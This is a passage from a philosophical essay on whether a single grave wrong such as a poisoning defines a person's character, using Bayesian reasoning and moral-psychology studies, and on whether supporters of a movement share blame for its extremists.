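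Labels can damage a reputation quickly. Moshikaro told Clearer Thinking that calling someone a racist for a social media post changes his moral standing if others accept the label, including his rights and duties and how people may treat him. The host, Spencer Greenberg, added that a label also implies a prediction about how the person will behave. A label can be literally correct and still unjust. "Sexual harassment", for example, can cover both a man who once told a lewd joke and a man who stalked someone for years.

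Moshikaro would keep labels but thinks they should reflect how serious the wrong was, and that judges should treat their lasting effects, such as lost jobs and voting rights, as part of the punishment. He says some American states even bar people with criminal records from working as hairdressers. He also argues that if we punish people because we take their choices seriously, we must take their choice to change equally seriously. The state that imposed a label should then remove it. He points to Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, which lets many people put old convictions behind them, although it excludes life sentences and so would never cover the firefighter.

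This is a better defence of leaving the person open to change than trying to separate him from his act. It treats both the murder and his later repentance as fully his.

### Victims and people who have to decide whom to trust

The uncle cannot forgive anyone, and nobody else has the standing to do it for him. His daughter can forgive the loss she suffered, but she doesn't owe the penitent any particular feeling by any particular date. If other people urge her to see the penitent as more than his worst act, they may seem to be asking her to care less about her father. Hieronymi's third belief, that the victim ought not to suffer such treatment, is a reason to let the daughter protest for as long as she needs.

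Matheson holds that when victims never again trust a wrongdoer who has redeemed himself, their distrust is often understandable but not fitting, since he is in fact trustworthy. In his example, the reader is told that the thief has redeemed himself. The daughter has only the penitent's conduct to go by, and a man who had not changed could imitate most of it. Her distrust may be reasonable even if it is mistaken.

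The same is true of employers. Suppose the manager of a care home thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the penitent would poison a resident for money, and 1 chance in 100,000 that another applicant would. She can reject him while believing he has almost certainly reformed. Moshikaro distinguishes this kind of risk management from punishment, and Oderberg allows employers to inquire into an applicant's character if the job requires it. But the manager cannot leave every question about the man open. She has to decide today who will handle the medicines, so she needs to estimate how he is disposed to act now, even if she never calls him good or bad.

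### Character or treatment

Much of this view is about how to treat people. Dignity limits what a court may do to the firefighter, and the value of reputation limits what his neighbours may say about him. Neither shows whether he is a bad man. Someone could follow all of Oderberg's rules and never speak ill of the firefighter while still suspecting that he is wicked.

The view partly answers the question about character by allowing for change over time. If character consists of lasting dispositions, a verdict on the man at 20 doesn't automatically apply to him at 60, and whoever judges him should be willing to revise it. The view therefore conflicts with the belief that a murder fixes a person's standing for life, but it is compatible with saying that the firefighter was a bad man when he poisoned his uncle.

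To deny that as well, a defender would have to show that the poisoning was poor evidence of what he was like at the time, or that he had no overall grade. A defender who says instead that nobody should pass such a verdict, whatever the evidence, is giving a rule for how to judge people. It may be a good rule, since people are often unfair and seldom know enough, but the man who hasn't changed would be just as dangerous if everyone followed it.

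## How much one act reveals about the person who did it

Kant thought that a single knowing wrong could expose the principle behind everything a person does. Vranas thinks one act should barely change anyone's opinion of a person. They cannot both be right about the poisoning. How much it reveals depends on how much more likely one kind of person is to do it than another, and the same is true of the rescues.

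### Why wrongs can reveal more than good deeds

In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people expect a narrow range of behaviour from some characters and a wide range from others. For example, people expect an honest person to act honestly almost all the time, but they expect a thief to act honestly most of the time too, since thieves pay for most of their shopping. If these expectations are right, one theft reveals a lot about someone, while one honest purchase reveals almost nothing.

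Motives also affect how much an act reveals. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, point out that people often have ulterior motives for doing good, such as wanting to make a good impression. A man who gives to a hospital may be generous, or he may want a wing named after him. It is much harder to think of a respectable motive for poisoning someone.

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston turned these ideas into a general account, which Rozin and Royzman summarise in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*. On this account, people give a behaviour more weight the better it distinguishes one category of person from the rest. Wrongs usually do this better than good deeds, so people give them more weight. Psychologists call this extra weight the negativity effect.

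The account also predicts that good performances outweigh bad ones when they reveal more about the person, as they do for ability. A chess master can lose a game through tiredness, so a loss reveals less about skill than a brilliant game, which a beginner couldn't play. Skowronski and Carlston confirmed the prediction in 1992. Dishonest acts outweighed honest ones, but someone who behaved very intelligently once and stupidly three times still seemed intelligent, which suggests that people don't simply give more weight to whatever is bad.

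### A calculation for one murder

Bayes's rule can show how strong this effect might be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of people are consistently willing to do grave harm for their own benefit, and that 20 percent of these people would at some point do something like poisoning a relative for a house, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone else.

In a population of 100,000 people, 2,000 would then have the readiness, and 400 of them would become poisoners. Of the other 98,000, 98 would become poisoners. About 80 percent of the 498 poisoners would therefore have the readiness. Bayes's rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that a person has the readiness are 1 to 49, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 200 (20 percent divided by 0.1 percent) gives new odds of 200 to 49.

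| What the observer knows or assumes | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a settled readiness | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the man | None yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| He poisoned his uncle for a house | 200 | 200 to 49 | 80% |
| He killed under strong provocation | 10 | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| He poisoned his uncle, but only 0.2% of people have the readiness | 200 | 200 to 499 | 29% |
| He poisoned his uncle and has done 40 ordinary good deeds | About 23 | 23 to 49 | 32% |

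The third row assumes that provocation makes people without the readiness 20 times as likely to kill, raising their figure from 0.1 to 2 percent, but leaves the figure for people with the readiness at 20 percent. Provocation would probably affect them too. If it doubled their figure to 40 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the probability that the killer has the readiness would be about 29 percent. Either way, the man who killed in a rage probably has no settled readiness to do grave harm, although he did as much harm as a killer who has it.

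The fourth row shows how much the conclusion depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. Two observers could agree on everything else and still disagree about the murderer because one thinks the readiness is ten times rarer than the other does.

Even at 80 percent, Kant's inference from the act to the whole person would be wrong about one poisoner in five. The calculation also doesn't measure the poisoner's other qualities. He could have the readiness and still be brave, generous to strangers and a loving brother.

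### What forty good deeds add

Suppose the poisoner has also done 40 good deeds, such as returning a lost wallet or sitting with a sick neighbour. Someone with the readiness would do each deed with a probability of 90 percent, and someone without it with a probability of 95 percent, so each deed has a likelihood ratio of 90/95, or about 0.947. One deed lowers the probability that he has the readiness only from 80.3 to 79.5 percent. Forty independent deeds multiply the odds by about 0.115 in total and lower the probability to 32 percent. It would take 98 such deeds to return it to 2 percent.

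Failing to do one of these deeds is much more revealing. Someone with the readiness fails 10 percent of the time and someone without it 5 percent, so a single failure doubles the odds that a person has it, and it takes 13 good deeds to bring the odds back down. This happens even if nobody is biased, because decent behaviour is common in both kinds of people and so does little to tell them apart.

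An observer therefore has to know about the missed opportunities as well as the good deeds. If the man helped 40 times and refused four times, the probability rises to 88 percent, higher than it was before anyone looked at the rest of his life. A list of good deeds compiled by his lawyer is weak evidence because the lawyer would leave out the refusals.

Good deeds done for show are weaker evidence of character. If the mayor is watching, both kinds of people may be equally likely to help an old man across the road, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Deeds that all have the same cause are also weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated deeds. Suppose the firefighter ran into 40 burning buildings because he loved danger. Once an observer knows this, the later rescues are unsurprising whether or not he has the readiness. In the extreme case, all 40 rescues count as one deed, and the probability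 stays at 79.5 percent.

A good deed can count for much more if it tests the disposition in question. Suppose the firefighter once found an aunt unconscious, knew that he would inherit her savings, and called an ambulance when he could safely have walked away. If a man with the readiness were only a fifth as likely to make that call as a man without it, the call would lower the probability that he has it from 80 to about 45 percent, roughly as much as 30 ordinary good deeds would. His rescues are better evidence of courage, but the poisoning gave no reason to doubt his courage.

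### How people combine several acts

Researchers have also studied how people actually combine acts when they judge someone. One early theory was that people average them, much as the averaging conception recommends. *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972) tested this with pairs of bad acts. First, 81 students rated single acts on a nine-point scale. After Birnbaum reversed the scale so that lower numbers meant worse acts, keeping a dime found in a telephone booth scored 8.79 and poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barked scored 1.95. Another 138 students then judged pairs of acts in two experiments.

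Averaging predicted the ratings well overall, with correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95. But when one act was much worse than the other, the students rated the pair closer to the worse act than averaging predicted. In the first experiment, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern. Birnbaum considered several explanations, including that serious wrongs are rarer and so carry more information, and that people agree more closely about how bad they are.

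These students judged only bad acts, so the experiments do not show whether good deeds can make up for a wrong. Birnbaum took up that question in 1973, and again with Dwight Riskey in 1974. According to Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of moral accounting*, this later work showed that someone who has done an extremely bad deed needs many good ones to restore their reputation, if they can restore it at all.

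Rozin and Royzman report a survey in which a few hundred psychology students said how many lives a murderer would have to save to be forgiven for killing one person, if he made each rescue on a separate occasion and at the risk of his own life. The median answer was 25. At least half of these students would therefore forgive a firefighter who had murdered one person but made 30 such rescues. The question was only about forgiveness, so they might still think him a bad man.

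Johnson and Ahn ran nine studies of how people weigh a harm against a good deed. In the first, 82 American adults read ten short stories about such things as littering and air travel. In half the stories someone only did harm, such as dropping two pounds of litter, while in the other half the person also made up for it, such as by picking up two pounds. Participants then said how much blame or praise the person deserved. The next three studies varied the amount, the timing and the kind of good deed.

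| Comparison | Who got less blame | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Littering only, or also picking up as much | The person who picked it up | 1.07 |
| Picking up as much, or twice as much | The person who picked up twice as much | 0.25 |
| Doing the good deed after the harm, or before it | The person who did it afterwards | About 0.6 |
| Picking up litter where one had dropped it, or in another city | The person who returned to the same place | About 0.2 |

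The sizes are in standard deviations, so a difference of 1 equals the typical variation among participants in the gap between their ratings of the two cases. Fully offsetting a harm in physical terms removed much of the blame but not all. Doubling the good deed hardly helped. The type of deed mattered only a little, and mowing a neighbour's lawn did not reliably earn less credit than picking up litter in another city.

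By these standards the firefighter acted in the worst order. Because his rescues came before the murder, he can look as if he thought they entitled him to commit a crime, even if he never thought so. If he had murdered first and then spent decades saving lives, he would appear to regret the murder.

In the remaining studies, Johnson and Ahn looked for what explained these patterns. Participants' opinions of a person's character predicted blame much better than their general moral theories did. In a study about people who paid to offset their carbon emissions, the effect of perceived character was about seven times that of believing the emissions broke a moral rule. Participants blamed the same person less for the same harm when the researchers gave the person a history of volunteering rather than infidelity and lying. They also thought people who had felt guilt or shame were less likely to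 repeat the harm than people who had felt nothing.

Most of the harms in these studies were small, so findings about something like two pounds of litter can't be assumed to apply to murder. The participants were also Americans recruited online who leaned liberal. The results are most useful as evidence about how people reason. People seem to treat good and bad deeds mainly as clues to what someone is like, rather than adding them up.

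The negativity effect doesn't always appear. It is clearer when the acts are extreme, and varies with how consistently the person behaves and how researchers measure opinions. Rozin and Royzman cite work by Michael Lupfer and colleagues that found no such effect when comparing people with only good traits and people with only bad ones. Bad traits may therefore outweigh good ones mainly when the same person has both, as the firefighter does.

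### Acts that seem especially revealing

The harm an act does is often a poor guide to how much people think it reveals about the person who did it. Uhlmann and colleagues call their account person-centred because they think people making moral judgements are often judging what someone is like rather than whether the act was wrong. People draw strong conclusions from acts that are rare or extreme, that have few possible motives, that the person chose quickly, or that involved a sacrifice or genuine emotion.

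In one experiment, participants imagined hiring a chief executive. They preferred to pay one candidate an extra million dollars in salary rather than hire another who wanted a $40,000 marble table, because they thought wanting the table revealed more about a candidate's integrity. In another experiment, participants thought a manager who mistreated only his Black employees revealed more about his character than one who mistreated everybody, although the first manager harmed far fewer people.

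The same thing happens with killings. Dena Gromet and colleagues gave participants descriptions of murders with and without signs that the killer had enjoyed himself, such as cutting up the body. Participants did not think these details made the killing more wrong, but they judged the killer more harshly and were more likely to recommend the death penalty. Barry relied on similar details when he called Robert Alton Harris callous and sadistic. Whether such details are good evidence of what the killer is like is still a factual question, since a poisoner might cut up a body because he enjoys it or because he is terrified and needs to hide it.

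New facts about an act can also make it less revealing. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson told participants about a man who broke into his neighbours' homes and took precious things. Some participants then learned that the houses were on fire and that the precious things were children, and their bad impression of him turned into a good one. Others learned only that the man had also saved a baby from a railway track, which softened their bad impression without reversing it.

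Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected “positivity bias”*, found that this kind of revision can even be larger when it is favourable. They gave 122 adults stories such as one about a fishing captain who refuses to buy nets that would spare dolphins. In one version, the captain seems to be protecting his crew's jobs, but then turns out to be selling dolphin fins on the black market. In the other, participants learn about the fins first and the jobs second. Both versions gave the same information, but participants changed their minds more when the second fact made the captain look better. This difference disappeared when the new information was unrelated to the original act.

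This fits the calculation. Another good deed adds a little evidence, but learning that the uncle had tortured the firefighter for years would change the likelihood ratio of the murder itself. Explaining the murder may therefore be a better defense of a murderer's character than listing the rescues.

### Bias or sound inference

The negativity effect could be a sound inference, because wrongs reveal more about a person than good acts do, or it could be a bias that makes people overrate wrongs. Johnson and Ahn think the rules their participants followed are fallible but rational. Someone capable of a harm is still capable of it after doing some good, and someone who does a great deal of good may be little more trustworthy than someone who does a moderate amount. Uhlmann and colleagues similarly defend people who condemn a man more for beating a cat than for beating his girlfriend, because cruelty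 to animals predicts a lack of empathy and later antisocial behaviour.

Rozin and Royzman doubt that diagnosticity explains everything. They argue that heroic acts are surely as rare and as diagnostic as murders, yet people seldom think one heroic act balances a murder. But an act is diagnostic only of particular traits. A brave person is much more likely than a timid one to run into a burning building, but a brave murderer may be almost as likely to do it as a brave person who would never kill. A rescue could therefore be extremely rare and still give little reason to think the rescuer harmless.

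Another difficulty is that some recent research suggests people have rather low moral expectations of one another. If so, wrongs should not surprise them much, and the rarity of wrongs can't explain why they weigh so heavily. But the evidence is mixed. When Johnson and Ahn told participants only that someone bought coffee on the way to work, the participants rated that person's character as mildly good, at 1.6 on a scale from −5 to 5.

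Other findings look more like bias. In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu asked 210 Americans to compare either two people who had donated 410 and 520 cans of food or two who had stolen the same amounts. On a seven-point scale, participants saw a larger difference in praise between the donors (3.33) than in blame between the thieves (2.65). A later experiment produced the same pattern for judgements of character. It is hard to see why 110 extra cans should reveal more about a donor than about a thief. Tan and colleagues found that people judging wrongs relied more on their feelings and so paid less attention to the amounts.

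An observer can also count the same wrong twice. According to *Moral contamination* (2022), a person's past affects how people see their good deeds but not their bad ones. Suppose an observer has already lowered their estimate of the firefighter's character because of the murder, and then dismisses each later kindness because a murderer did it. The murder then counts again every time, and no amount of kindness could change the observer's mind. Discounting a kindness is reasonable only if the murder makes a selfish motive for it more likely, for example because the firefighter needs a good report for his parole hearing.

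In experiments by Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein, described in Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, people also needed more evidence to decide that someone's character had improved than to decide that it had got worse. The calculation justifies some of this difference, since one failure could outweigh a dozen good deeds. But we can't tell whether participants waited too long to recognize improvement without knowing how often good and bad people do good deeds and commit failures like these.

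### Consistency from one situation to the next

The more consistently people behave across situations, the more one act reveals about them. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this consistency by giving thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would know. The average correlation between a child's behaviour on different tests of honesty was only about 0.23. If half the children cheated on each of two tests with that correlation, a child who cheated on the first would have about a 62 percent chance of cheating on the second, compared with about 38 percent for a child who didn't.

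Children were much more consistent when the situation stayed the same. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at nearly 0.8 with doing so on a similar test six months later. The firefighter's crime may therefore predict fairly well what he would do about another inheritance, but only poorly whether he would lie to a friend. This supports Vranas's preference for local judgements.

A long record is also more reliable than any part of it. If single acts correlate at r, a standard formula gives the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of n acts:

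correlation = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.23 and each set has ten acts, the correlation between the sets is 2.3 divided by 3.07, or about 0.75. A child who cheated often in ten varied situations would probably cheat often in ten others. This is a good reason to look at more than one act before calling someone dishonest.

But a single act can be informative even when correlations are low, though Vranas's argument seems to assume otherwise. In the invented example, the correlation between having the readiness and becoming a poisoner is about 0.4. Suppose that both kinds of people were 20 times less likely to poison anyone. The correlation would fall to about 0.09, because almost everyone with the readiness would poison no one. Yet the likelihood ratio would still be 200, and a poisoner would still have an 80 percent chance of having the readiness. A correlation measures how well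 an act separates people with a trait from people without it across a whole population, so it can be tiny for a rare act that reveals a lot about the few people who do it.

### What people convicted of homicide do next

Reoffending rates can test how well a serious crime predicts what a person will do later. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed people released from prison in 15 states in 1994. Of those who had served time for homicide, 40.7 percent were arrested for a new offence within three years, but only 1.2 percent were arrested for another homicide. "Homicide" here includes manslaughter as well as murder, and an arrest does not prove guilt.

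Predicting that a released killer would get into some kind of trouble would have been right fairly often, but predicting another killing would almost always have been wrong. Still, the 1.2 percent rate was several dozen times that of the general population. American police were then making roughly 8 arrests for murder a year for every 100,000 people, or about 0.025 percent over three years. Part of that gap exists because most of the released killers were men, while the general population includes children and many old women.

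Reoffending rates can be lower still among people a parole board releases after a long sentence. The Stanford Criminal Justice Center reported in 2011 on 860 people convicted of murder whom California had paroled since 1995. Five had gone back to jail or prison for new felonies, none of them for another murder. The board had chosen people it thought safe, and many had grown old in prison, so the result doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had gone free at once.

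These figures fit poorly with the harshest reading of the invented calculation. If 80 percent of killers had the readiness, and 20 percent of those would kill again if given another lifetime of opportunities, about 16 percent of all killers would kill again. Three years is much less than a lifetime, but 1.2 percent is little evidence of a rate that high. One explanation is that most homicides are more like the killing in a rage, for which the calculation gave 17 percent, than like the poisoning. Another is that people change, especially as they age.

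A third explanation is that the opportunity never returns, as with the unchanged man who has no rich relatives left. A parole board can therefore use reoffending rates to estimate how dangerous people like the firefighter usually are, but the rates are weaker evidence of whether he has become a better man.

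## Whether members of a loose group share blame for its extremists

The poisoning was the firefighter's own act, whatever it reveals about him. The same is true when a supporter of a movement kills for it. Suppose a movement campaigns against a new airport, and one supporter shoots the planning official who approved it. The other supporters did not shoot the official, so anyone who blames them for the murder too has to explain how they could share his guilt.

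### Lewis's case against shared guilt

The British philosopher H. D. Lewis thought that members of a group could never share guilt for what another member did. In *Collective Responsibility*, Lewis (1948) argued that if guilt were literally shared, everyone in a group would deserve the same praise or blame whatever they had done. A member who killed someone would then be no worse than a member who had tried to stop him. People could also become morally worse because of someone else's choice, which Lewis found "plainly preposterous".

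He thought several ordinary practices make the idea seem more sensible than it is. People take pride in gifted relatives, but a musician's brother with no ear for music deserves no credit for the musician's concerts. A teacher who can't find the culprit may punish the whole class, and sanctions against an aggressive country hurt its infants. Such measures may sometimes be useful, but they don't make the innocent guilty. A prime minister who "takes the blame" for a colleague accepts the political consequences, and may deserve admiration for it.

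People also talk about several wrongs as if they were one. In Lewis's burglary example, a habitual criminal leads the break-in and a reluctant novice helps him. An acquaintance with a grudge against the victim supplies information, someone else covers the escape, and a receiver sells the goods. "It is not one crime that we have but many," Lewis wrote. Each person is guilty in proportion to their own part, so the acquaintance may be the worst of them even though he never entered the house.

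Lewis also held that people are guilty only of conduct they believed to be wrong. This would clear a killer who thought it was his duty to shoot the official, and few people would accept that. But we can reject this claim and still agree that guilt depends on a person's own conduct. A more serious difficulty for Lewis is that some harms seem to involve more blame than the sum of the individuals' shares.

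### Groups that can act

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes this example from Philip Pettit and argues that such an organisation can be to blame in its own right. He admits that a shortage of individual blame doesn't prove this, since a freak stampede may be no one's fault.

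List therefore sets three conditions. The group must be an agent that can judge its options morally and act on those judgements, have access to the information it needs, and control its choices. A company can meet these conditions through its board and procedures. Peter French, whose account of organisations is similar, points out that some statements can be true only of groups, such as that they disbanded or passed an amendment.

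The movement against the airport doesn't qualify, because it has no body that could consider or decide on a murder. List says the same of the pedestrians in a stampede, and suggests that the industrial working class may also be too amorphous. A registered charity inside the movement could qualify, and if its board had voted to pay for the gun, the charity itself would be to blame. Even then, French denies that blame would automatically pass to every member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that members who openly resist their group's wrongdoing do not share the blame, although Juha Räikkä thinks they do if they still support the system that makes the wrongdoing possible.

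Some philosophers set a lower standard, which social movements may well meet because their members have common interests and pursue projects together. Larry May proposes two conditions for calling an act collective. The members' relationships must enable each of them to do things they couldn't do alone, and some members must have authority to present their acts as the group's. A mass march with recognised organisers might meet both conditions. The murder does not meet the second, because nobody had authorised the killer to act for the cause, although he said he was doing so.

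### Failing to organise

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be responsible as a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes one of her cases, in which three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. He needs a tourniquet, but they fail to agree on what to do first, and nobody does anything. Held blames the three together for not organising themselves into a group that could act.

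The encyclopedia objects that one sensible person could have taken charge, so the three people failed individually and the group bears no further blame. Held's argument is stronger for the strangers who watch a beating they could have stopped only by acting together. Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, adds that strangers are collectively to blame only if they know what they should be doing together.

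Supporters scattered across a country did not know this before the murder. They faced no emergency and had no reason to expect one. But if the killer had posted his plan in a chat group with 12 other members, those who read it would be to blame for doing nothing, even if the group had no rules or officers. Lewis could still describe this as up to 12 separate failures, since any one of them could have called the police.

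Held divides groups into organised ones, such as states and corporations, and random gatherings. Radenovic (2024) objects that she is too quick to conclude from this division which groups can be responsible. A movement fits neither description well. Its supporters can't make decisions collectively, but they have had years to get to know one another, while the pedestrians had minutes. A second murder is also easier to foresee after a first. Campaign organisers can then reasonably be expected to agree on how to report threats, even if none of them was to blame for the first death. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility because it concerns who should prevent further harm, not who is guilty of past harm.

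### Faults and attitudes that members share

Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways of holding a group responsible, only one of which treats the group itself as being at fault.

| Basis of responsibility | Example | Does it cover the movement? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group answers for what a few members did | A ship's crew loses shore leave because several sailors misbehaved | No, unless its members accept such an arrangement |
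| Every member has the same fault, but only one member's fault leads to harm | Many people drive drunk and one of them hits someone | Only if every supporter has the killer's fault |
| Every member's fault contributes to the harm | Looters in a mob | No, only the supporters who contributed |
| The group is at fault, whatever its members' individual faults | A ferry company with bad safety standards | No, since it cannot decide anything |

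Feinberg thought that punishing everyone for the wrongs of a few makes the most sense where people depend closely on one another. In some clans in harsh country, people must stick together to survive, and families accept that they will answer for a relative's crimes. People who have signed the same petition don't depend on one another in this way.

The drunk drivers are more like supporters of a movement, because they never act together. Feinberg says the driver who hits someone is guilty of more than the others, but isn't necessarily more guilty. Similarly, a supporter who longed to shoot the official and lacked only the opportunity may be as bad a person as the killer. But he would be just as bad if the killer had stayed at home, so the murder adds nothing to his guilt. A critic who says that all the supporters have this fault needs evidence about them beyond the killer's guilt.

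May would hold some supporters responsible for the death itself. In *Sharing Responsibility*, he argues that people with racist attitudes share responsibility for racist violence in their community even if they take no part in it. He thinks people have at least partial control over these attitudes, which help maintain a climate where violence is more likely. On this view, the murder adds to these supporters' guilt because it is one of the harms that the climate led to.

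May's argument covers people who hold a certain attitude, and they may be only some of a movement's supporters. Everyone in the campaign thinks the airport is a mistake. Some also think the officials who approved it are vermin, as do a few people outside the campaign. Opposition to the airport may have made the murder more likely, since nobody would have killed for a cause that didn't exist, but the same is true of the plan to build the airport. An attitude has to be faulty as well as dangerous before anyone can be to blame for it, so the argument applies to contempt for the officials but not to opposition to the airport.

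It is also hard to see how one man's private contempt contributed to a murder by someone he never met. Anthony Appiah is reluctant to say that a community's wrongs taint its members unless those members have a strong causal connection to the harm. May can reply that a climate consists of many people's attitudes, none of which makes much difference alone. This reply is convincing when people express their contempt to one another, but less so when a man keeps his to himself, although he may still be a worse person for it.

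### One murder and the people around it

These theories can disagree about the same supporter, so it helps to consider particular people. The killer is to blame because he chose to shoot the official.

A speaker had told a rally that the official deserved a bullet, hoping that someone would act on it. Gregory Mellema's list of ways to be complicit in another person's wrong includes commanding, advising, consenting to, praising and failing to stop it. The speaker advised it. Under Christopher Kutz's Complicity Principle, he is accountable even if the killer had already made up his mind. As Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes the principle, people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong, whatever difference they make. A second speaker said only that the airport would ruin the valley. He isn't to blame, even if the killer later names that speech as his inspiration.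 A third called the officials murderers every week without wanting anyone to die. He is to blame if he should have foreseen that someone might be killed.

A donor gave the killer £500 for the cause and suspected he would buy a gun with it. Kutz's principle fits the donor less well, because he wanted to help the campaign, not to take part in a killing. His fault is recklessness, because he risked someone else's life when he could have asked what the money was for or refused to give it. If the killer had spent the £500 on leaflets and used his grandfather's gun, the donor would have been just as reckless but would not have contributed to the death. Someone who gave the same sum to the charity with no reason to suspect anything did nothing wrong.

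An organiser heard the killer threaten officials but kept him on because he was her hardest-working volunteer. She is to blame because she had the power to remove him and her position gave her a duty to take the threats seriously. Lewis similarly says that a minister who keeps a wrongdoing colleague in office against the public interest is morally responsible for that decision, not for what the colleague did. Even if dismissing the volunteer had not saved the official, warning the police might have.

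The morning after the murder, another supporter posted "One down". Mellema counts praise as complicity, but this praise came too late to cause the death. The supporter is to blame for approving of a murder, and perhaps for encouraging the next one. If he had cheered earlier attacks and the killer was hoping for the same applause, he would share some blame for this murder too.

The supporter who said nothing is the hardest to judge, because it matters what she knew and when. Her silence was a grave wrong if the killer had told her his plan, but it had no part in the murder if she only learned of it from the news. McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, holds that members of a group may be liable for a practice from which they do not dissociate themselves. But he is concerned with lasting practices such as racism, which can benefit members of a privileged group who never asked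 for the benefit, and a single murder is not a practice. If attacks continued until frightened officials abandoned the airport, a supporter who quietly welcomed the result would be closer to the group members McGary describes.

The last supporter went on one march three years ago and has never heard of the killer. He did not contribute to the killing, did not know about it beforehand and could not have prevented it. The philosopher Karl Jaspers, writing about German guilt after the war, held that human solidarity makes each person responsible for every injustice in the world, especially crimes they know about. That responsibility might extend to this supporter, but it would also extend to the airport's builders, so it is no reason to blame the movement in particular.

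Blaming the speaker or the organiser does not reduce the killer's blame. Michael Zimmerman imagines several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. It would be strange if each of them became less responsible whenever another person came to help. Zimmerman would hold every willing participant fully responsible, while Lewis and Feinberg would consider how much each one did. Neither approach would assign each of 10,000 supporters a ten-thousandth of the guilt for the murder.

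### Extremists and the people they claim to represent

*Anatomy of Extremism*, by J. M. Berger, who studies extremist movements, gives a reason not to blame everyone who believes in a cause when a killer says he acted for it. Berger distinguishes the extremist in-group, a movement based on a demand to harm outsiders, from the eligible in-group, the people the movement claims to represent and from whom it seeks support. Al-Qaeda and the Ku Klux Klan are extremist in-groups. Al-Qaeda's eligible in-group is Sunni Muslims, and the Klan's is white people.

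Extremists can claim to represent people without their consent, and those people often rebuke them. The extremists may respond by declaring that the dissenters no longer belong to the group, which makes them what Berger calls the "ineligible in-group." When the Islamic State tried to consolidate its control of parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, it massacred Sunni Muslims who opposed it.

Extremist writers also complain at length about their own side. *The Out-Group in the In-Group* (Berger, 2021) examines *Siege*, a 160,000-word neo-Nazi book by James Mason. Mason criticises white people and other neo-Nazis at greater length than the groups he wants to attack. Abdullah Azzam likewise writes more about Muslims who "sit back" than about the enemy in *Join the Caravan*, his 1987 work urging Muslims to fight the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. An extremist's claim to act for a group is weak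 evidence that the group supports him if he also complains that its members refuse to follow him.

Some people in the wider category may still share the blame because they give the extremists money or shelter, but they would be to blame for that help, not for being Sunni or white. Jan Narveson thinks responsibility also depends on whether people can choose to join a group and to leave it. People usually can't choose to join or leave an ethnic group. They can choose to join or leave the campaign against the airport, but someone who chooses to oppose an airport hasn't thereby chosen a murder.

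The Klan is different because harming people is part of its purpose. Someone who knowingly joins and supports it is intentionally taking part in that project, so Kutz's principle applies even if he never attacks anyone, and a critic can fairly blame him for what the group does. But such violence isn't extreme by the Klan's own standards, so blaming its members is not a case of judging a group by members who depart from what it stands for.

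### The demand to condemn

People often call on ordinary members of an attacker's group to condemn the attack. Most of the debate has been about Muslims and terrorism. Religion News Service's *Seventeen years after 9/11, Muslims are still presumed guilty* (2018) reports that former President Obama and Pope Francis, among others, urged Muslim leaders to speak out.

The Daily Beast's *Lefties Channel Murdoch to Defend Muslims* argued that demanding that Muslims denounce terror isn't Islamophobic, because everyone should denounce it. But a duty everyone shares is no reason to ask Muslims in particular. Someone who asks only his Muslim neighbour must think that she has some special reason to answer.

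Boghossian and a co-author suggested in *Skeptic* magazine that the line between Islam and Islamism, a political ideology, is blurry, and that Muslims make it clearer when they denounce terrorism. They call this a costly signal, meaning one that is hard to send insincerely because it requires a sacrifice. Condemnation might also discourage attackers. Berger thinks that disapproval from an extremist's in-group can help weaken the psychological drivers of violence. However, he was writing about Americans protesting against federal immigration agents in Minnesota, and he doesn't measure the effect.

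A third reason is consistency. *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* argues that refusing to blame someone can be hypocritical, just as blaming can, and that people who are relevantly involved have a duty to blame if asked. If a supporter of the campaign denounces every punch thrown by the airport's security guards but won't discuss the murder, it is fair to ask him why. His own earlier statements are the reason for the question, so asking it doesn't presume that he had anything to do with the murder.

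In *Presumed Guilty*, Todd Green, a scholar of religion, agrees that everyone should condemn terrorism, but he objects to demanding that Muslims do so on the assumption that they sympathise with terrorists until they prove otherwise. He also thinks people who make this demand wrongly assume that Islam is the driving force behind terrorism. In the Yaqeen Institute's *Why Don't Muslims Condemn Terrorism?*, Green adds that Americans work hard to forget violence by white Christians, and that focusing on Muslims helps them do so.

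Brookings' *Paris killings require more than mere condemnation* argues that terrorists want the public to assume that ordinary Muslims secretly sympathise with them, because this suspicion divides Muslims from everyone else. The gunmen in Paris claimed to be defending the Prophet's honour, yet their victims included a Muslim policeman, Ahmed Merabet. People who demand that Muslims condemn terrorism also ignore what Muslims have already said. The National describes a seminar at which someone asked the Muslim participants why they hadn't spoken out against terrorism, and a religious scholar responded by showing a huge book he had written on the subject.

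Green's objection is strongest when people treat silence as a sign of sympathy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the campaign's supporters secretly approve of the murder, and that 1 percent of them publicly condemn it anyway, compared with 5 percent of the other supporters. Both rates are low because few people make public statements about anything. A sympathiser is then 99/95, or about 1.04, times as likely to stay silent as another supporter, so learning that a supporter has said nothing raises the probability that she approves only from 10 to 10.4 percent.

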